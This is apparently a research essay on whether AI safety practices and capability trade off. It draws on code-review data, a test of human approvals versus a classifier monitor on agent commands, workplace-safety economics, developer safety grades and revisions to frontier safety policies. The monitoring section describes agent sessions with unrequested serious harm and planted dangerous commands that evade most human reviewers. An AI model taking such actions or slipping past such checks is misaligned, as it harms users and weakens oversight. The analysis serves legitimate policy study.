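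The review rate for the heaviest users of AI agents fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. About 30 points of the 50-point gap between them and everyone else already existed in early 2024, perhaps because these users tend to run their own projects and have nobody to ask for a review. The remaining 20 points or so could be due to agents, or to whatever else changed for these people over two years.

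Some firms have dropped human review on purpose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that one company, StrongDM, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." More often, review seems to decline gradually. Developers in the same study described fatigue from the volume of code, followed by shallow or skipped reviews. Many said that AI reviewers improved speed and quality, but developers who used them were no less likely to have trouble keeping up. This might be because those with the most code to review are also the most eager for help.

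### Approving what an agent does

People who use coding agents face a similar choice many times an hour. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action, such as running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), mentioned earlier, found that experienced users approved less and interrupted more. According to a summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in over 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for experienced users.

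Some users may have stopped approving every step simply because they never liked that setting, as Anthropic notes. But users also seem to be switching to watching the work and stepping in when something seems wrong. Whether this makes them less safe depends on how much the approvals protected them.

Requiring users to approve the agent's actions probably provided very little protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading them. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about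 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode caught 89% of the same commands.

| | Dangerous commands caught, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers alone | 143 |
| Automated check alone | 937 |
| Either one | 943 |

The testers caught 143 commands on their own, but only 6 that the automated check had missed. The two kinds of monitoring are close to perfect substitutes here, so a firm that already has the automated check loses almost nothing by dropping the manual one.

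Anthropic ran this test on its own product, and the company benefits when customers let Claude work for longer. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a deleted database would not have hurt them, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The people who chose auto mode may have differed in other ways, and another AI model did the grading.

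For many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode's lighter monitoring was no monitoring, rather than careful approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because tiresome permission requests were leading its engineers to bypass the checks.

People also still check the things they can judge. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to approve a single action. A person who reads the plan and leaves the individual commands to software checks fewer things than before, but is probably checking the right ones.

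Cheaper monitoring may in turn encourage firms to use more AI, as one would expect if the two are complements. Anthropic says that auto mode makes it practical to leave its models running for hours on large tasks. Its business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests than those who don't, though developers who are keen on AI may be more likely both to switch it on and to write more code. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the classifier's computing, but a week later it made auto mode the default for many of the same customers, so it is hard to tell whether the lower price of monitoring led to more AI use.

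It is less clear that automated reviewers can adequately replace human ones at the company He and colleagues studied. Nobody there planted faults to see who would find them. A dangerous command is also easier to recognise than a subtle mistake in a program's design, and an AI reviewer might share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, as Catalini and colleagues warn. Code review is also meant to ensure that a second person understands the code, so a company that relies on automated reviewers could end up with nobody who knows how its product works, even if the reviewers catch every bug.

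IBM's figures also don't fit a move to cheaper monitoring very well. If firms had been replacing staff approvals with software approvals, the use of governance technology would probably have risen as approval processes became less common, but it fell from 39% to 33%. Either those firms had fewer controls or the two samples differed.

A firm that adopts a better safety check can still have more accidents if it then uses far more AI. In Anthropic's test, the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands and the automated check missed 11%. A firm that switched from human review to the automated check would let more dangerous commands through only if its agents attempted more than about eight times as many. That could happen if the firm went from a few supervised sessions a day to dozens of agents running overnight. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

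## How financial pressure affects safety in other industries

Few of the AI studies so far record what a firm did when its cash suddenly rose or fell, or when an inspector arrived. Employers in other industries have counted injuries and accidents for decades. Economists have combined these records with events that firms didn't choose, such as a tax change or a random inspection, to test whether firms cut safety when they are short of cash and whether output falls when they are forced to improve it.

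### Firms that are short of cash

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury counts from a US government survey with the accounts of 2,251 firms from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), its workplaces had about 5.6% more injuries per hour worked the next year. Injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5%. These estimates compare each workplace with itself over time. Injuries were linked to a firm's past debt but not its future debt, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt.

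A firm's debt could still reflect something else that affects safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three outside events. In 2004, a tax break let firms bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008, the credit crunch hurt firms whose debts happened to fall due then. When oil prices rose, oil companies had more cash to spend on their other businesses. Each time, injuries fell where cash increased or rose where it decreased.

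Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would cut injuries by 8% to 12%. The events they studied were smaller than that, and their figures imply that the tax break cut injuries by about 2.4% and the credit crunch raised them by about 2.8%. The oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces, owned by 19 firms, and in the credit-crunch test, injury trends in the two groups already differed before the crunch. But it is hard to think of a single other explanation for the same pattern in all three tests.

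Safety spending may be easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. Firms generally don't track it. Cohn and Wardlaw give the example of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed the explosion on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. For a typical airline in the 1980s, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, so it probably isn't just that well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

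Rose found that the link between airlines' finances and their accidents was strongest for small airlines, with no clear effect for large ones. Large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or regulators may watch them more closely. Accidents are also so rare that the estimates are imprecise, even with 30 years of data. Earlier studies with smaller samples had found little connection.

### Firms that are close to a target

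Some firms cut safety when they are doing reasonably well. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found more injuries at firms that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. ISHN's *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations* reports a difference of roughly 12%. The firms that met or just beat forecasts had also increased workloads and cut easily postponed spending.

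BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports a similar finding from a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its goal, and each 10% deviation from the goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This is hard to explain by a shortage of cash alone, since an airline far below its goal is presumably shorter of cash than one just below it.

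The effect of financial pressure on safety also seems to depend on who applies it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety gets worse when a firm breaks the conditions of a loan and its creditors push it to cut costs. But *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) finds that safety improved at publicly traded American companies after private equity investors bought them, largely with borrowed money. Injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% compared with similar workplaces. The improvement appeared in the second year after the buyout and lasted at least until the fourth. Inspectors also found fewer violations, so the companies probably weren't just reporting fewer injuries.

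Injuries fell less where the buyout involved more debt, so debt may still have harmed safety at these companies, but other changes seem to have outweighed it. Executives told the researchers that the new owners monitored operations more closely and concentrated on the core business. Injuries also fell more at companies that many analysts had followed before the buyout, perhaps because managers no longer had to worry about meeting quarterly forecasts. However, private equity firms may pick companies that were about to improve anyway.

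### When the product becomes more valuable

When the price of a firm's product rises, the firm has more cash for safety but also loses more revenue whenever it stops work for training or repairs. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) measured both effects at American metal mines between 1983 and 2015. They used the world prices of 16 metals, which no single American mine can influence.

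When the price of the metal a mine produces rose by 10%, injuries per full-time worker rose by about 1.5% in the next quarter. Inspectors also found about 1.3% more safety violations, so the extra injuries probably didn't come only from digging in more dangerous ground. Injuries also rose among experienced miners, so new recruits can't explain the whole increase.

To isolate the effect of cash, Charles and colleagues looked at companies that mine several metals. If the price of silver rises, a company with a silver mine and a gold mine can spend some of the extra money at the gold mine, where an hour of lost production costs no more than before. When the prices of the metals from a company's other mines rose by 10%, a mine's injury rate fell by about 0.2%. More cash therefore made mines safer, but when the price of a mine's own metal rose, the incentive to produce outweighed this effect.

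This is close to the theory section's question of what happens to safety when capability becomes more profitable. Here safety got worse. Safety and production could be substitutes in mining, or they could be complements that compete for the same workers' hours. The study's results are consistent with both explanations.

### When inspectors impose safety

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. In testimony to Congress with the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The fall in injuries appeared to last at least five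 years.

The researchers counted insurance claims instead of using the firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often require firms to keep fuller logs, which can make it look as though inspections caused injuries.

They also checked whether the inspected firms grew more slowly.

| | Estimated effect of inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
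| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

Inspected firms were also no more likely to close. By 2006, 4.4% of them had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results make a large loss of jobs unlikely, but they can't show that the safety improvements were free. Sales could have fallen by as much as 8%. By Levine's figures, the average firm saved about $6,600 a year in claims, or roughly 0.3% of its payroll. Even if its improvements cost several times that much, the loss would be too small to show up in the table. The study also didn't measure the cost of rules that firms already followed without an inspection.

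Inspections also reduced injuries outside California. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a federal programme that assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years. They estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most.

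### How both findings can be true

Firms can cut safety to save money even when having more of it would do little harm to output, as the theory section's firm with a frozen budget shows. When capability became more profitable, the firm cut safety from 2 to 1.67, which gives it a profit of 4.17. Suppose an inspector makes it raise safety back to 2. If it can borrow the extra money at negligible cost, profit rises to 4.28, because the firm had been leaving out safety work that would have paid for itself. If it can't borrow and has to cut capability from 2.33 to 2, profit falls to 4, a loss of only 4% that a study like the one in California could easily miss.

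Inspectors may also improve safety by pointing out hazards that managers hadn't noticed, which has nothing to do with budgets. The two findings also come from different kinds of firm. Cohn and Wardlaw studied companies with average assets in the billions of dollars, while the California firms each had a single site and averaged 34 employees. None of these studies tested both questions on the same firms.

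The California inspections are also the kind of event needed for the test described in the section on testing, since they changed safety and presumably little else. The estimated effects on growth are slightly positive but close to zero, so they are consistent with weak complements, weak substitutes or no interaction.

### What carries over to AI firms

The finding about cash probably applies best to deployers with tight budgets. If the bank with the refund agent had a bad year, it could save money immediately by cutting the staff who review refunds, and might not notice the harm for months. The benefits of AI safety work are at least as hard to measure as those of a new valve.

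Frontier developers have had ample outside capital, so they are less likely to cut safety for lack of cash. The results from mining may be more relevant, because when demand for AI is booming, each week of testing before a release costs more in lost sales, and a developer can't easily make up the lost time. The software company in the section on deployment speed was also short of time rather than money. A developer that has promised investors a certain revenue or launch date may also behave like the firms that narrowly beat their profit forecasts.

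However, researchers would find it much harder to detect a cut in AI safety. American workplaces in Cohn and Wardlaw's data had about 4 injuries per 100 employees a year, so a small change in safety shows up quickly across thousands of sites. Serious AI failures are much rarer, and firms have no common duty to log them, as they have for injuries. A developer could go years with weakened tests for dangerous capabilities before anything went wrong. Recorded AI incidents might even rise at firms that improve their monitoring, as recorded injuries do after an inspection.

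Employers also pay for part of the harm when a worker gets hurt, through insurance premiums, lost working time and the higher wages people demand for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that these costs total very roughly $99,000 per injury. The costs seem to protect safety when firms are under pressure. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between profit targets and injuries was weaker where claims had a larger effect on a firm's premiums. Many AI harms fall on people outside the firm or cannot be traced to a particular system, so an AI firm under similar pressure may have less reason to avoid cutting safety work.

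The finding that safety requirements do little visible harm to output is even harder to apply to AI. In California, firms and their insurers recovered some of the cost through fewer claims, and inspectors could check for hazards they already understood. A bank required to monitor its refund agent would also recover some of the cost by losing less money to wrong payments. But a developer required to test for a rare catastrophe would save nothing in a normal year and lose sales if the tests delayed a release.

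## What frontier AI developers have kept and dropped

Nobody keeps AI accident records as good as the injury records in the last section. But the companies that build the most capable models publish safety policies and test results, so outsiders can compare the companies and see what each has changed as its models improved.

### How nine developers compare

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They used evidence available by June 3, 2026. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much each indicator should count. Grades ran from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), and the institute averaged them within each area and then averaged the area scores.

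| Developer | Score | Grade in July 2026 | Previous grade | Has a safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Yes | No |
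| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No | No |

The three companies with the highest scores also make the strongest public models. DeepSeek, which scored near the bottom, had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April 2026. This is co-adoption again. The leaders are also richer and more closely watched than the rest, and nine companies are too few to adjust for those differences.

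Models improved a great deal in the half-year between the two editions, but of the eight companies graded both times, four got a lower grade and only Meta got a higher one. Some of the fall may come from two indicators the institute added, on safety incidents and military use.

xAI is a useful test case because it competes with the leaders on capability but fell from fourth place to seventh on safety. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. They also criticised reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. A company can evidently build advanced models with little safety work. That doesn't make the two substitutes, since even complementary safety work may not pay for itself.

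xAI also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition, so part of its fall may reflect silence. All five companies that answered the survey rank above all four that didn't. Answering is itself one of the indicators, and the institute accepts that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

"Current harms" is probably the area that depends least on what companies disclose, since it uses safety tests of the models and reports of incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- there, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. In risk assessment, which relies more on companies' own documents, the two Chinese companies got an F and the two Western ones a C+. The developers therefore seem to differ less in how their models behave than in the safety work they can show.

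The institute also has its own position, as a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In the institute's web summary, David Krueger, one of the experts, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A developer whose leaders think extinction is unlikely will do badly in the "existential safety" area, where no company got more than a D+. Judging by the letter grades, though, leaving that area out would hardly change the companies' ranking.

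### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. The version that took effect in May 2025 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025) was built around capability thresholds. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3.

If it couldn't do so immediately, Anthropic could use temporary measures that protected people equally well, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were impossible too, it promised to withdraw the model from use. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until it could protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

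A footnote made this pledge conditional. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace this clause to the policy's second version, from October 2024. The original policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency".

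OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Under either clause, the least careful company can lower the standard for the others.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Stuart Russell, another of the experts, writes in the web summary that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the policies, which allow such a release but don't plan one. The weakened pledges are about what companies will do in the future, and Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic, whose change was the most discussed, didn't lower any safeguard already in use.

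### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 safeguards. Protecting model weights against theft by most governments is now a recommendation for the industry, as is making a strong argument that the most capable models won't cause a catastrophe. The company no longer promises to pause if its safeguards fall short.

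Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress toward them. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report that explains how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead with them. If part of the reason is that rivals pose the same risks, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees it, must both approve the report.

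Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release. Anthropic said in February that none of its models required such a review yet, although it was running trials.

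An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a big lead |
| All rivals with such models clearly have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
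| A rival clearly has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover the situation Anthropic expects, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The pattern resembles Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader is safer when its lead is larger. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

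### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a forecast, since Anthropic says the situation hasn't arisen yet. Its rivals seem to reason the same way. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

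In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it was able to apply the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but that it might find the next levels impossible to reach without other companies and governments. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could always have paused, but it doubted that it could meet the higher standards and still keep up with its rivals.

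In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, gives competition less weight and describes the change mainly as a correction of design flaws. A company that must pause once a model crosses a threshold has an incentive not to find that one has. Karnofsky writes that this incentive put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic would have had to present a formal case that it had made the risks of a model with that ability acceptable. Two weeks later, a new policy removed both this capability threshold and the requirement. This doesn't prove that Anthropic skewed its assessment of the model, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks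 anyway. But strict rules about safeguards can make a company less honest in its evaluations, so the two safety practices may work against each other.

Many critics objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, describes the change as abandoning many earlier commitments. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but says the policy always allowed for revision and that critics have given few specific examples of people relying on it. Karnofsky works for Anthropic, and one commenter complained that hardly anyone had mentioned the financial interests involved.

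Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a pledge the company wouldn't keep. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

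Four later versions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic stated explicitly that it can still pause when it sees fit, and under the current wording it would "strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But the threshold for highly capable models has become harder to reach. According to the changelog in version 3.4, from July 2026, a model doesn't cross it if AI tools merely keep progress from slowing down. That version also requires Anthropic to show the complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas earlier versions promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

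### Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic's handling of its strongest models in 2026 is the best evidence that safety and capability can be complements for a developer. Its Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and web browser. The Future of Life Institute reports that it also wrote working attacks without human guidance, for less than $50 in the cheapest cases. In April Anthropic limited the model to selected organisations, and in June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with the safeguards described earlier. Those safeguards let Anthropic publicly sell a class of model that it had been unwilling to sell to everyone without them.

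Anthropic was willing to delay a product even when its published policy didn't require it to. The company held Mythos back because of its hacking ability, although cyberattacks weren't among the policy's thresholds.

Within days of the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 under export-control rules, citing national security. Anthropic later redeployed the model. A developer can therefore meet its own standard for release and still lose sales if the government isn't satisfied. The order doesn't show that the safeguards were poor, because export controls concern who may use a technology as well as how safe it is. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions.

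### Practices that enable a release and practices that delay one

A developer can profit from a safeguard that lets it sell a stronger model. Suppose its profit from a weaker model is 50 without classifiers and 48 with them. Without classifiers, it would sell a stronger model only to a few vetted customers, for a profit of 20, but with them it would sell that model to everyone, for a profit of 90. The classifiers lower profit by 2 with the weaker model and raise it by 70 with the stronger one, an interaction effect of +72.

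As a developer's models earn more, extra testing that delays each release costs it more, as does the earlier safeguard with a constant safety tax. If the testing prevents harm only to outsiders, the developer therefore has more reason to skip it.

The large gain from classifiers exists only because something, such as the law, customers or the company's own rules, keeps the developer from selling the stronger model to everyone without them. If it sold the model that way and earned 95, adding classifiers would cost it 5 instead of earning it 70, and the interaction effect would be −3.

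Anthropic's old policy was a rule of this kind. Karnofsky believes that the company wouldn't have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without this policy or a very similar one. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. His account is only suggestive evidence, because it is an insider's judgement about what would have happened without the policy. He is also unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

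Karnofsky thinks the next level of safeguards would have had a quite different effect. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company would need protection against state-backed attackers within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to put that protection in place in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting sales so much that the effect would be similar. The table sorts the main practices at Anthropic by how they affect a release.

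| Practice | Effect on a release | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous requests | Allow a wider release | Kept them and made them cheaper to run |
| Access for vetted customers only | Allows some sales of a model too dangerous for the public | Used it for Mythos |
| Risk reports and roadmaps | Little, since their schedule doesn't depend on releases | Added them |
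| Outside review of risk reports | Little, since reviewers can't block a release | Added it, mostly for future models |
| Security against state-backed theft | Could delay the strongest models for years | Made it a recommendation for the industry |
| Pausing when safeguards fall short | Delays training and release | Dropped the general pledge |

At Anthropic, practices that enable a release have mostly grown, while firm commitments that could only delay one have shrunk. The company's reporting has also grown, although it brings in no obvious revenue. Karnofsky's stated aim of getting the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain" would produce much the same pattern.

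Developers can also loosen a standard they must meet before a release. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed their security part so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic said its main concern was large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft.

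There is less evidence about other developers, but it fits the same pattern. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework but weakened its commitments on pausing. Meta tested its models more and described the threats in more detail but weakened its pledge. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies wrote fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the law may explain some of this growth better than capability does. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro and still published the weights, so the removal also seems to be a practice that enables a release.

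### Testing time, staff and money

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. It also notes that Google DeepMind published the safety report for a leading model weeks after releasing the model. Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, because developers can automate much of the work, but some kinds of testing can't be sped up.

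Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology. It said in its announcement that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Faster progress therefore makes a slow test less useful for the next release, unless the developer waits for the result. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that no company had run such a trial on the leading models they graded.

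Anthropic also tests less often than it first planned. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent rounds were crowding out more thorough work. The previous round had finished three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The change may well have improved each assessment, but a fast-moving company can release several models in six months.

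Testing before internal use is weaker still. Only OpenAI told the institute how its outside testing relates to internal use. It said outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff. Testing earlier would have made OpenAI's engineers wait for a better tool, which is a drawback for a company that uses its models to build the next ones.

Developers publish fewer figures on staff and money. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that ASL-3 security would require roughly 5% to 10% of its employees, but this wasn't a count of the people who did the work. The institute couldn't grade spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap. If developers published their safety staffing and spending each year beside their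 total staff and computing budgets, outsiders could at least see whether safety work was keeping pace with the rest of the company.

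## What the answer implies for regulation

A government can tax AI, subsidise it, make safety tools cheaper or require a minimum level of safety. Each policy affects both how much firms use AI and how safe they make it, and the side effects depend on whether capability and safety are complements or substitutes.

### What four policies do in each case

The table applies the policies to the firm from the theory section, with R at 1. Each pair of numbers gives capability, then safety. The tax, the subsidy and the price cut are each 0.25 per unit, and the minimum standard is 0.5 above the level of safety the firm would choose on its own.

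| | Complements (k = 0.5) | Substitutes (k = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 2, 2 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Cheaper safety tools | 2.17, 2.33 | 0.50, 1.00 |
| Tax on AI | 1.67, 1.83 | 0.33, 0.83 |
| Subsidy for AI | 2.33, 2.17 | 1.00, 0.50 |
| Minimum standard | 2.25, 2.50 | 0.42, 1.17 |

If safety practices and AI capability are complements, firms will probably use more AI when the government helps them buy monitoring software, and spend less on safety when it taxes AI. The tax may still reduce harm, because the firm cuts capability by twice as much as safety. If they are substitutes, subsidising AI reduces safety by a quarter, and the minimum standard leads the firm to cut its AI by more than a third.

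If safety and capability are complements, the minimum standard raises AI use, but only up to a point. If firms without AI are exempt, the firm would give up AI once the standard passed 4 units of safety, or 1.33 units if the two are substitutes. In each case, that is twice the safety level the firm would choose without a standard.

A government that doesn't know whether safety practices and AI capability are complements or substitutes still has some fairly low-risk options. Cheaper safety tools and a moderate minimum standard raise safety in both cases, while a tax on AI or a subsidy for it raises safety in one case and lowers it in the other.

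### When firms are short of money or time

In the theory section, the firm with a frozen budget of 4 cut safety to 1.67 when AI became more profitable, even though safety and capability were complements. A grant of 1 that the firm must spend on safety would raise safety by only 0.5, because the firm would move some of its own money from safety to capability. A shared tool, such as a public set of tests, might work a little better. If it reduced the money needed for each unit of safety by a quarter, safety would rise to 1.95 and capability from 2.33 to 2.54.

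Money helps less when a firm is short of time. Announcing a rule a year before it applies gives the firm time to hire and train reviewers. When developers are racing each other, a waiting period that applies to all of them gives each one time to test without falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly argues that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. But developers can use extra time to improve capability, just as they can use a grant, so a waiting period would probably work better if the law also specified what safety work they must finish during it.

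### Why harm to outsiders justifies rules in every case

Suppose each unit of capability causes 0.25 units of harm to outsiders and each unit of safety prevents 0.25. The firm then chooses less safety than is best for everyone in each of three cases. With complements, it chooses 2 units of safety, while the best level is 2.17. With substitutes, it chooses 0.67, while the best level is 1.17. With complements and a frozen budget, it chooses 1.67, while the best level is 1.83.

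If the firm had to pay for this harm, it would choose the best level itself in all three cases, and the regulator wouldn't need to know k. This is a strong argument for liability when victims can trace the harm to the firm and the firm can afford to pay, but neither is likely for a catastrophe.

Harm to outsiders doesn't always mean that total safety spending is too low. In Choi's model, the best combination for everyone included half as much AI as the firm chose, and therefore less security spending. A regulator may therefore need to limit risky uses of AI as well as require safeguards.

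### How a weak standard can make AI less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a model to show that a minimum safety standard can lower safety if it applies only to deployers. In the model, the regulator announces any standards, and a developer and a deployer agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then builds an AI system with some level of safety, at a cost equal to the square of that level. The deployer can then make the system safer, at a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Each unit of final safety brings in one unit of revenue.

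If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no standard, each adds safety until the cost of a little more equals its half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25. Final safety is then 0.5, and each company earns 0.19.

Suppose the deployer must reach a safety level of 0.49 or stay out of the market. If the developer does nothing, the deployer must supply all 0.49, which costs 0.240. Its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it makes a small profit and complies. The developer earns 0.245 without doing any work, which is more than 0.19. Final safety therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

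The table shows what happens at other levels, still with an equal split.

| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 for the deployer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the deployer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the deployer | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
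| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

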